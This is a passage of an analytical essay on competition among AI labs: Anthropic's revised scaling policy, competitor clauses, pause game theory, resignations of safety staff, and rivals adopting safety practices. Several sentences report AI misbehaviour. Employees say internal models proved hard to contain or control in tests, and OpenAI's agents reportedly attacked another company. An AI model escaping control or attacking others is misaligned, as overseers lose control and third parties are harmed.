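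Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that the old promise distorted Anthropic's judgment of risk. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced the company to pause, perhaps for years, so there was enormous pressure to conclude that the model had not crossed it. He says he felt that pressure, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

He also thinks that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The ASL-3 rules led many departments to cooperate on filters against dangerous requests, and he believes the company would not have achieved such strong protection without those rules. The requirements for the next level seemed so hard to meet that staff could only try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make gradual improvements and hope for more time.

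The argument about distorted judgment is good, but it applies to any rule with serious consequences, including the laws that Amodei now wants. His proposed laws address the distortion by giving outside evaluators a role in judging the danger. Anthropic could in principle have kept its promise to pause and let an outside body decide when it applied. Karnofsky would probably have objected that the promise itself was a mistake, since he doubts that a pause by one company would usually help.

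Anthropic's claim that pausing alone would make the world less safe is also less certain than it sounds. In Gan's model of three labs, restraint by one lab still reduces risk more than a quarter as much as restraint by all three. The good Anthropic does by staying at the front would have to outweigh that reduction. It might, through research and influence, but the company has asserted this more than it has demonstrated it.

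Engadget notes that Anthropic dropped the promise on the same day that news broke that the Pentagon was pressuring the company over military uses of Claude. The pressure is unlikely to explain the change, because Karnofsky had been pushing for it since February 2025.

### Was the promise ever binding?

One critic has written that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens, and that they never said it depended on other companies adopting something similar. He argues that a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can rewrite the condition whenever its leaders think a pause is a bad idea.

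Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression of a firm promise, and he wishes the policy's first version had given less of that impression. But he points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that he had written publicly about escape clauses from the beginning. He rejects the idea that Anthropic can change its policy at will, since this revision took a year of difficult work. He has also seen few specific examples of people who made important decisions because of the promise.

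A year of internal argument might well stop a company from abandoning a promise in a panic, but it did not protect Anthropic's promise from a sustained change of opinion among its leaders. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while others raced ahead, had not yet arisen. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that the promise would require a long pause within two years. Anthropic dropped the promise before that happened, so nobody learned whether it would have paused. Karnofsky considers this better than waiting until the last moment, when other companies would have learned from a sudden change that they could scrap any inconvenient promise.

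Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They say Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, used its escape clause and been tempted to play down the danger, or dropped the promise openly and offered something in return. They prefer the last option, and they value the Risk Reports because these cover internal models and explain the company's decisions.

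They also see drawbacks. Deploying a dangerous model in breach of a clear promise would have caused a scandal, but admitting the danger in a report and carrying on probably will not. Other companies may copy the weaker promises without the added openness. They think Anthropic could have made more unconditional commitments, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals, and should push harder for regulation if it believes no company can solve the problem alone.

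They were less alarmed than others partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If competitors also doubted that it would, the old promise did little to slow the race. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, one firm's caution slows its rivals only if they believe in it.

Chris Painter of METR, quoted by Engadget, liked the emphasis on public reporting but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. The worry seems justified, because an explicit rule gives employees and outsiders a clear point at which to object, even if the company then breaks the rule.

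Law may restore some of what Anthropic removed. California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish safety frameworks. The EU's code of practice also asks signatories to proceed only if they judge a model's risks acceptable. Signatories still make that judgment themselves, but they cannot change the requirement on their own.

### The disputed promise about the frontier

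Some people believed that Anthropic had gone further in its early years and promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities at all. This belief has some support, since Anthropic said it held back the first Claude to avoid speeding up progress. One commenter has also written that Amodei told some early investors that Anthropic would not advance the frontier, and that they believed him.

Many employees deny that the company ever promised to stay off the frontier. The evidence is mostly people's memories of private conversations, and they may have mistaken a statement of current intentions for a permanent commitment. A company can also stay off the frontier by not publishing methods that help others, not releasing the most capable model, or not training it, and these would affect the race very differently.

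This dispute bears on the later one. The critic collected employees' statements about the policy binding Anthropic while asking them about the frontier. He says they contrasted any vague talk about capabilities with the Responsible Scaling Policy, which they called an explicit commitment he should hold Anthropic to. Anthropic now competes openly for first place and has dropped the part of the policy he cared about most.

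Amodei made a new promise of sorts in November 2026. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds in parentheses that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This goes further than Appendix A because it does not depend on competitors, but it depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe and sets no test that an outsider could apply.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

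OpenAI made almost the opposite promise in its 2018 Charter. It worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, would become a race with too little time for safety. It therefore promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger might be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

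OpenAI's pledge to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI would remove a competitor from the race, which no clause in Anthropic's policy does. But OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, and a company that thinks itself the most careful may never find one that does. OpenAI has kept competing with Anthropic, whose leaders talk about safety at least as much as OpenAI's do.

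OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could reduce its own requirements in that area. It would first have to confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

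Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is vaguer. The company presented some safeguards as recommendations to the industry, explaining that they do much less good unless the whole field adopts them. Whether it followed them itself might depend on whether others did.

| Policy | What a rival must do to change the company's duties | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Come close to AGI while being careful | OpenAI stops competing |
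| Anthropic, version 2.0, 2024 | Reach a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Fail to adopt similar safeguards | Google DeepMind may not adopt them either |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, but not to the rival's level |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, 2026 | Show that its own model is safe, or fall well behind | Anthropic must delay if its own safeguards are not good enough |

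OpenAI's 2025 clause is the most careful of those that allow lower safeguards, because it requires an actual release and sets a minimum. However, that minimum depends on the least careful developer. If OpenAI and a competitor with the same clause both have safeguards worth 8 on a scale of 10, and a third company releases a similar system with safeguards worth 3, both could drop to 4 and remain more protective than the third. The requirement not to increase overall risk might prevent this, but each company would judge for itself whether it had met that requirement. An event like the open release of GLM-5.3, whose safeguards Anthropic found easy to defeat, could test such a clause.

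### Two developers waiting for each other

A competitor clause can be reasonable. If a rival will build the same dangerous system next month regardless, a careful company that stops may lose its business and influence while doing the world very little good. But the clause becomes a problem when each company would have stopped if the other had.

Suppose two developers, A and B, are each about to build a dangerous system and must decide whether to wait for better safeguards. The numbers are the values they place on each outcome, with A's first.

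| | B waits | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A proceeds | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both would most like to wait together. But if A expects B to proceed, A does better by proceeding too, for a payoff of 2 instead of 1. Waiting together and racing together are both equilibria, as in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model. The next table shows what A does under three policies.

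| What A knows about B | Always wait | Wait unless B is racing | Proceed until B is waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is waiting | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| Nothing reliable | Waits | Waits | Proceeds |
| B is racing | Waits | Proceeds | Proceeds |

A company that always waits makes the sacrifice Anthropic fears whenever its rival is racing. It can avoid this by waiting unless it sees the rival racing, or by proceeding until it sees the rival waiting. These two policies lead to different decisions only when a company cannot tell what its rival is doing. If neither company can tell, both wait under the first policy, while under the second both proceed, although each would have preferred to stop.

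Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's rewrite as a change in the starting point. The old policy began with strong safeguards and allowed weaker ones if rivals were careless, while the new one begins with weaker requirements and adds stronger ones if rivals are careful or far behind. AI developers are normally uncertain about their rivals. Karnofsky says it is very hard for Anthropic to know what safeguards its competitors have, or even how capable their internal models are, and he expects Appendix A to do little good or harm.

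Two companies that both adopted Appendix A could get stuck in a race even with perfect information. If they were level, neither would have the lead that triggers the first promise. The second promise applies only once the rival can argue strongly that its model is safe. If neither could do so yet, neither would have to wait, and both could race without breaking any promise. A rival's willingness to wait would not trigger the second promise, which depends on what the rival has already achieved.

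The old starting point had weaknesses too. A company that hid its progress could take advantage of a rival that was waiting. A false rumour could also end the restraint, because A would start racing in response, and B would then see this and join in.

One company can try to break the deadlock by waiting first. Suppose A thinks there is a probability p that B will follow. If A must commit itself for the whole race, waiting is worth 4p + 1 × (1 − p), and this beats racing, worth 2, only if p is above one third. Now suppose A can wait for a short time and resume if B does not respond, so that a failed attempt lowers its outcome only from 2 to 1.8. The condition becomes

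4p + 1.8 × (1 − p) > 2

which holds if p is above about 9 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show why a short, visible delay that the company can end may be a better opening move than a permanent promise. It also has to be long enough for rivals to notice, check and answer.

None of this helps if B would rather race alone than wait together. If racing while A waits were worth 5 to B instead of 3, B would have no reason to match A's restraint, and only an outside authority could make it wait. Karnofsky thinks some of Anthropic's competitors are like this, so he does not regard the race as mainly a coordination problem. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that, at about the time of the rewrite, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Two rivals who both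 say this may have the payoffs in the first table, where each would wait if the other did, and embedded evaluators could help them find out whether they do.

### How often companies keep their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the broadest attempt to measure compliance, scored 16 companies on an earlier set of commitments, made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was about half. Companies scored lowest on protecting their models from theft, averaging 17 percent. The scores are based on what companies had disclosed, so a low score, particularly on security, may reflect secrecy as well as neglect.

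Most of the evidence about the Responsible Scaling Policy comes from Anthropic. In October 2024 the company reviewed the policy's first year and listed four shortcomings. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that none of the shortcomings had created much risk. Anthropic has since promised to commission an outside review of its procedures about once a year, but that review does not cover whether its decisions were wise.

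Anthropic's record on the new roadmap is good so far. By April 2026 it had met two of its goals by launching ambitious security research and completing an internal report on how keeping more data could improve its safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October it also finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, almost three months early. Anthropic had said it was only moderately confident of reaching that goal, so the target was not trivial.

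These goals required money and skilled staff, but none required Anthropic to stop training or selling its models. Even an excellent record on such promises is weak evidence of how a company would treat a promise to wait.

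## Departures and warnings from safety staff

Employees can often see whether a company is keeping a promise long before outsiders can. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to look for ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured, to be provided over the next four years. Less than a year later, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team.

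### OpenAI's safety teams in 2024

The two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, announced within hours of each other in May 2024 that they were leaving. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, wrote that he was confident the company would build safe and beneficial AGI. But Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, places the resignation amid disputes over how much priority safety should get. Those disputes followed the board's brief removal of Sam Altman the previous November.

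Leike wrote more bluntly that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He did not mention rivals. Fortune reported later that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the fifth of computing power it had been promised. OpenAI still had three years to keep the promise, but the team no longer existed.

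Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly when it got close to AGI. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he said the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After Vox published the terms in May, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares and released former employees from the promise.

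These terms make it hard to tell whether people who had left OpenAI quietly were content or protecting their savings. In an open letter that June, several former employees wrote that AI companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns (The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*).

In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how well the company and the world were prepared for AGI. Miles Brundage, who led that work, left at the same time. He wrote that neither the world nor any frontier developer was ready, and that OpenAI's leaders would not dispute this. He said he was leaving mainly to publish more freely and be more independent.

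### Resignations in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February 2026. In his letter to colleagues, which he posted as *Why I Left Anthropic*, he warned that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises. He also wrote that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He did not say where the pressures came from, but he had described them in internal documents that confidentiality agreements prevent him from sharing. He did not mention competition in the letter, and he planned to explore a degree in poetry, though readers could still take the letter as evidence of a race.

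Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week over the company's advertising strategy, including its plan to put ads in ChatGPT, according to Global News. OpenAI had also just dismantled its mission alignment team, which was supposed to ensure that AGI benefits everyone (Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026)). The team's former head, Joshua Achiam, was still at OpenAI that July, so closing a safety team does not always mean that its members leave the company.

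Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September reached far more people. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. As Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had absorbed this but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected any rival to be less responsible.

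Coxon named competition more clearly than Leike or Sharma had, but he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He feared that it would, because he thought people under pressure to race have to cut corners. He had been at the company for only four months and worked on pretraining, not safety. His testimony is therefore mostly a forecast, though he knew how his colleagues justified their work.

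He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which is a good reason to believe he was sincere but does not make his forecast more accurate. His post had more than 115 million views within days, while Leike's had drawn 6.1 million, but a larger audience does not make the forecast more accurate either. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference in views to timing, since by September the American public had turned against data centres.

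Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic at about the same time but didn't explain why until November. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes how good intentions can weaken a company's caution. Staff who believe that Anthropic will do more good than its competitors have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. He was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before Anthropic would make a decision that risked putting it behind.

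He points to Anthropic dropping its promise to pause even if other developers did not, and reversing a decision to stop offering "zero data retention", under which it does not keep customers' data. Both changes are public, so readers can check them, but the link to competition is partly his interpretation.

Zarkesh also thinks Anthropic has a reason to believe the worst of its competitors, because the better they look, the harder it is to justify racing them. People inside the company are therefore poorly placed to judge impartially Karnofsky's view that rivals would welcome a slowdown by Anthropic, though Karnofsky may be right. Zarkesh says he did not recognise the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left. He still gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for its research and its recent sacrifices.

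### Who blamed competition

Three years before Coxon, Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. He told the New York Times in May 2023 that Google had been careful about what it released until Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine and threatened Google's main business. Hinton was still working at Google when Microsoft did this.

| Person | Work | Left | Main reason given | Did they blame competition? |
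|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI research, Google | May 2023 | To speak freely about risk | Yes |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance, OpenAI | April 2024 | Lost trust in the company | Yes, in a later interview |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-led Superalignment, OpenAI | May 2024 | A new project | No |
| Jan Leike | Co-led Superalignment, OpenAI | May 2024 | Products came before safety | Not directly |
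| Miles Brundage | Led AGI Readiness, OpenAI | October 2024 | Freedom to publish | Not as his main reason |
| Zoë Hitzig | Research, OpenAI | February 2026 | Advertising | Not as her main reason |
| Mrinank Sharma | Led safeguards research, Anthropic | February 2026 | Values and unnamed pressures | No |
| Shaya Zarkesh | Research infrastructure, Anthropic | About August 2026 | Doubts that Anthropic does good overall | Yes |
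| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining, Anthropic | September 2026 | The race to superintelligence | Yes |

None of the four people who blamed competition led a safety team, though some of the others did. This may be because heads of safety teams mostly argue with colleagues over staff, chips and launch dates, and encounter competitive pressure only through those disputes. Nine people are too few to be sure, and the list includes only people who chose to explain themselves.

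Former employees' accounts have other limits. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Ivan Vendrov (2026), who joined the company in 2022, warns that he wrote little down at the time, held a junior role for a few months, and remembers emotional moments best. Those are also the moments he can describe without violating the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. The public is therefore much more likely to hear how it felt to work at a company than which tests it skipped.

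Landymore points out in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that resignation letters can also promote their writers and clear them of blame, while other people leave without commenting.

### Warnings from people who stayed

Agreement from current employees adds some credibility to warnings from those who resign, because the two groups have different motives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He also believed the company was trying its best (The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and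 fear of less responsible competitors.

The largest collective statement is the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026, which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed on the first day. Willison (2026) gives a total of 1,324 by early August. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. They say competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

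Support varied between companies. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count from the first evening that compares signatures with the number of staff listed on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

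These shares are a lower bound on agreement, since many employees may not have seen the letter that day. Anthropic's higher share fits its reputation for hiring people who worry about AI, but Amodei and several other founders also signed, which made it easy for their staff to do the same. In a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that evening, 267 of 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, were anonymous, even though OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

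That endorsement makes the letter hard to classify as dissent. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Executives also benefit from the idea that nobody can slow down alone, because it excuses their company from trying. Some signatories went further in their comments. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he had seen how the pace of AI "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety". Leo Gao of OpenAI called the race deadly and argued that coordination was the only way out, since no one was willing to stop alone.

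The agreement was broad partly because the letter was mildly worded. Mowshowitz thinks this was deliberate, so that people could sign without accepting any particular view of the danger, and he supports that choice. Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would probably destroy humanity, objected that the letter was still "softpedaling".

Mills (2026), in the November Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the two companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, and that the models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge feared that executives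 would put profits before safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even when doing so hurt the company.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but the companies have more than 15,000 employees between them, so "many" could mean dozens or thousands. Mills also reports that several employees of frontier companies thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Marks had said almost the opposite in September, that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)). They could both be right if executives worry about AI in general but underestimate the problems their own researchers see.

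### How often safety staff leave

A few famous resignations are weak evidence about whether safety staff leave more often than other people. Measuring that requires a count of who left and who could have left. Kokotajlo gave a rough count for OpenAI in August 2024, when he told Fortune that about 30 people had worked there on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained after several months of departures.

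The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in its 2025 *State of Talent Report* that 67 percent of OpenAI's recruits were still there after two years. At that rate, a group of 30 would lose five or six people in a year. By Kokotajlo's count, about 14 left in less time, so OpenAI's safety researchers seem to have left unusually fast in 2024. But the count comes from a critic who had already left, the group was small, and its membership depended on his definition of safety work.

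Anthropic's workforce looks steadier. SignalFire put its two-year retention at 80 percent, slightly above Google DeepMind's 78 percent, and Zarkesh writes that not many people leave. Those estimates cover hires in all roles and predate the 2026 resignations, so they don't show whether Anthropic's safety staff have begun to leave more often than its engineers or salespeople.

### Where they go

Seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021. Former employees told Nolan (2026), for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and some said personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei also played a part. Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed that August but left within months. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave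 OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way.

SignalFire's ratio gives some support to the idea that careful companies attract worried staff, which the recruiting part of the race to the top depends on. But engineers also move for money, interesting work or a fast-growing company, and the ratio does not separate safety researchers from other staff. Some safety staff move in the opposite direction. In February 2026 Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic to become OpenAI's head of preparedness, responsible for getting ready for severe risks (Hawley (2026), in *A 'World in Peril'*).

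Many of the best-known critics did not join a rival. Kokotajlo went into forecasting, and Coxon said he was leaving the industry. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. Adler told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". If that opinion spreads, Anthropic will find it harder to recruit the kind of people who once joined because they were worried about AI.

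Departures can also add competitors to the race. Anthropic's founders left one frontier developer and created another, and Sutskever later co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which also aims to build superintelligence. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, an extra competitor normally raises the risk.

### Whether the old employer becomes less careful

Losing the employees most worried about safety could make a company less careful, because fewer people would be left to object. The timing of events at OpenAI does not clearly show this effect. OpenAI had already compressed its GPT-4o tests into a single week when Sutskever and Leike resigned, so their absence cannot explain that schedule. Testers complained of even shorter schedules in 2025, but automation, demand and competition had also changed by then.

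By August 2026 OpenAI was in some ways acting more cautiously than Anthropic. It slowed the release of Astra because of possible critical cybersecurity risks, while Anthropic said its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). That summer the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded Anthropic C+ and OpenAI C for safety (Gonzales' *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (2026)). The small gap suggests that losing its safety leaders did not ruin OpenAI's caution. OpenAI might still have acted earlier and more carefully if they had stayed, since it slowed down in 2026 only after its agents had attacked another company.

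Employees who leave can also put pressure on their employer from outside. OpenAI abandoned its non-disparagement terms after former employees exposed them. Amodei published his first essay on pacing within a week of Coxon's resignation, but he gave other reasons for the essay and, given its length, had probably started it before Coxon's post appeared.

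## Whether rivals adopt the cautious firm's practices

A careful leader loses none of its lead by taking precautions if its rivals take the same ones. Amodei's race to the top depends on rivals doing this voluntarily. Several practices that Anthropic adopted early have since appeared at other companies, but this alone doesn't show that those companies copied Anthropic. Governments asked for some of the practices, and several companies can adopt the same practice in response to one alarming incident.

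### How four practices spread

| Practice | Early adopters | What happened next | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI published one in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta and xAI (in draft) in February 2025 | British government requests in 2023, and the Seoul commitments of May 2024 |
| Regular public risk reports | Anthropic, February 2026 | Large developers write partly similar documents | The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 |
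| Embedded outside evaluators | Anthropic, September 2026 | Six companies signed an accord favouring similar steps later that month | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Special safeguards against biological misuse | OpenAI, April 2025, and Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI added stronger ones in July 2025 | Models at both companies became dangerous at about the same time |

Defenders of the race to the top most often cite safety frameworks. OpenAI's is the best candidate for imitation, because it came only three months after Anthropic's. But METR, then called ARC Evals, had also helped develop the idea, and the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. OpenAI announced that October that it was working on a framework, so it may have begun before it saw Anthropic's.

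Meta published its safety framework about 17 months after Anthropic did, and the timing suggests that it was meeting a diplomatic deadline rather than responding to competition. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to publish frameworks before a summit in Paris the following February. Meta published its framework about a week before the Paris summit. If it had been worried about losing recruits or customers to Anthropic, it would have had little reason to wait that long.

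Anthropic may still deserve some credit for Meta's framework. The companies at Seoul promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Anthropic had published a similar policy eight months earlier, which gave officials a working example. If it does deserve credit, its influence came through governments and owed little to the market forces Amodei describes.

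Looser terms can also spread. Four months after Anthropic adopted its competitor clause, Google DeepMind made some of its safeguards depend on the rest of the industry, and OpenAI added its own clause two months later. Nobody has shown that either company copied Anthropic, but the timing is about as consistent with imitation as the timing of the original frameworks.

It is harder to tell whether rivals are copying Anthropic when they publish risk reports. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic published a similar document with Claude 2 that July, so Anthropic sometimes follows its rivals despite its reputation for caution. Anthropic's Risk Reports go further than system cards because they also cover internal models and explain why the company is going ahead. But developers who signed the EU's code of practice in 2025 had already agreed to send regulators a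 report justifying the risks of each major model, and since January 2026 SB 53 has required large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A rival that now starts to publish something like a Risk Report could easily be building on work it already does for regulators rather than copying Anthropic.

Anthropic also helped shape SB 53. In his October reply to Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed, at a time when supporting regulation was politically dangerous for the company. If that is right, Anthropic raised its rivals' standards by helping to pass a law that binds them.

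Embedded evaluators appear to be the practice that has spread fastest. Amodei committed Anthropic to them on 12 September 2026 and writes that the company has since begun working with them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed 17 days after his commitment and, he writes, advocated similar steps across the industry. But signing a document in favour of outside checks is much easier than giving an outsider an employee's access. The attack on Hugging Face in July had also given every developer, including Anthropic, a reason to want better checks.

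Rivals probably adopted biological safeguards more because they had similar evidence of the risk than because they followed Anthropic's example. Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic's safeguards are strict because trials produced worrying results and because the company has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons. Any competent rival running similar trials would have found similar results. OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025 with a monitor for dangerous biological requests, a month before Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards. Commercial pressure works against strict safeguards, since some rivals advertise looser filters to Anthropic's customers.

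Rivals have also had a mixed record of adopting restrictions on models with strong cyber abilities. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request. Z.ai's delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 looks more like imitation of Anthropic's wait for Mythos, but it was too short to provide much of the same protection.

Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls on chips, which Anthropic still backs.

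### Whether the gap is narrowing

The best-known comparison of developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, in which a panel of experts grades companies on a scale where an A is worth 4 points. The table compares scores from the summer 2025 and summer 2026 editions for the seven companies that appear in both.

| Company | Score, July 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Gap behind Anthropic, 2025 | Gap behind Anthropic, 2026 |
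|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | – | – |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | 1.58 | 1.34 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | 2.02 | 1.78 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | 1.41 | 2.01 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | 2.27 | 2.19 |

Five of the six rivals came closer to Anthropic over the year. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the two most likely to be near the front, closed between a quarter and a third of the gap. xAI fell much further behind. This pattern roughly fits a partly successful race to the top, in which the nearest competitors respond to Anthropic's example and others are free to ignore it.

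The result depends on the starting point, though. Since the winter 2025 edition, OpenAI's grade has fallen from C+ to C, and the grades of Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have fallen too. Only Meta's grade has risen. Anthropic's stayed at C+, so its lead over most of its rivals grew. The institute also raised the number of indicators from 30 to 37 between the two summer editions, and a different set of indicators can move a score by a tenth or two without any change in behaviour.

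The grades for separate subjects are more informative. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a C+ for risk assessment. For governance and accountability, Anthropic has a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. A company can copy a rival's way of testing models fairly quickly but would struggle to copy its legal structure.

Progress looks weakest on existential safety, which covers companies' plans to control AI that might threaten humanity. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported in December 2025 that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had some of the worst grades possible. In July 2026 all three had an F, and Anthropic had only a D+. Rivals that matched Anthropic on existential safety would still be badly prepared, in the panel's opinion.

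Companies can also become more alike because the leader weakens its own commitments. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. Companies earn points for what they write down and disclose, which is also the easiest part for rivals to imitate.

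### The recruiting argument

Amodei attributes the spread of practices mainly to recruits, who tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He writes that this works "almost without fail", but he calls the practice "X" and names no company, so outsiders cannot check any case. He also thinks people underestimate such effects because they happen implicitly and in many places at once. That may be true, but such effects would be hard to detect whether they were strong or weak.

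Mowshowitz thinks it is usually good when rivals adopt Anthropic's safety practices to compete for recruits, but he sees how this competition could mislead everyone involved. People who want a job at Anthropic have to fit its culture, which gives them a reason to praise its safety practices. A rival may then overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits. That mistake could still raise standards for a while, but the pressure would fade once the rival noticed that it could hire perfectly good engineers without adopting the practices.

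There is little evidence beyond Amodei's account. SignalFire's figures show that OpenAI was losing engineers to Anthropic, but not that it changed a practice in response. A convincing case would be a practice that a rival adopted soon after losing candidates over it, with no summit, law or accident to explain the change. Of the four practices above, only OpenAI's safety framework comes close to meeting this standard.

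In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) calls the strategy deeply flawed but grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. CA23 also thinks Anthropic's commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. A critic's concession deserves more weight than a company's praise of itself, but CA23 offers a general judgment without measuring the effect.

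### Making everyone faster

Amodei admits that a careful company at the frontier also pushes its rivals to move faster. When it releases a strong model, they learn what is possible and have a reason to release their own sooner.

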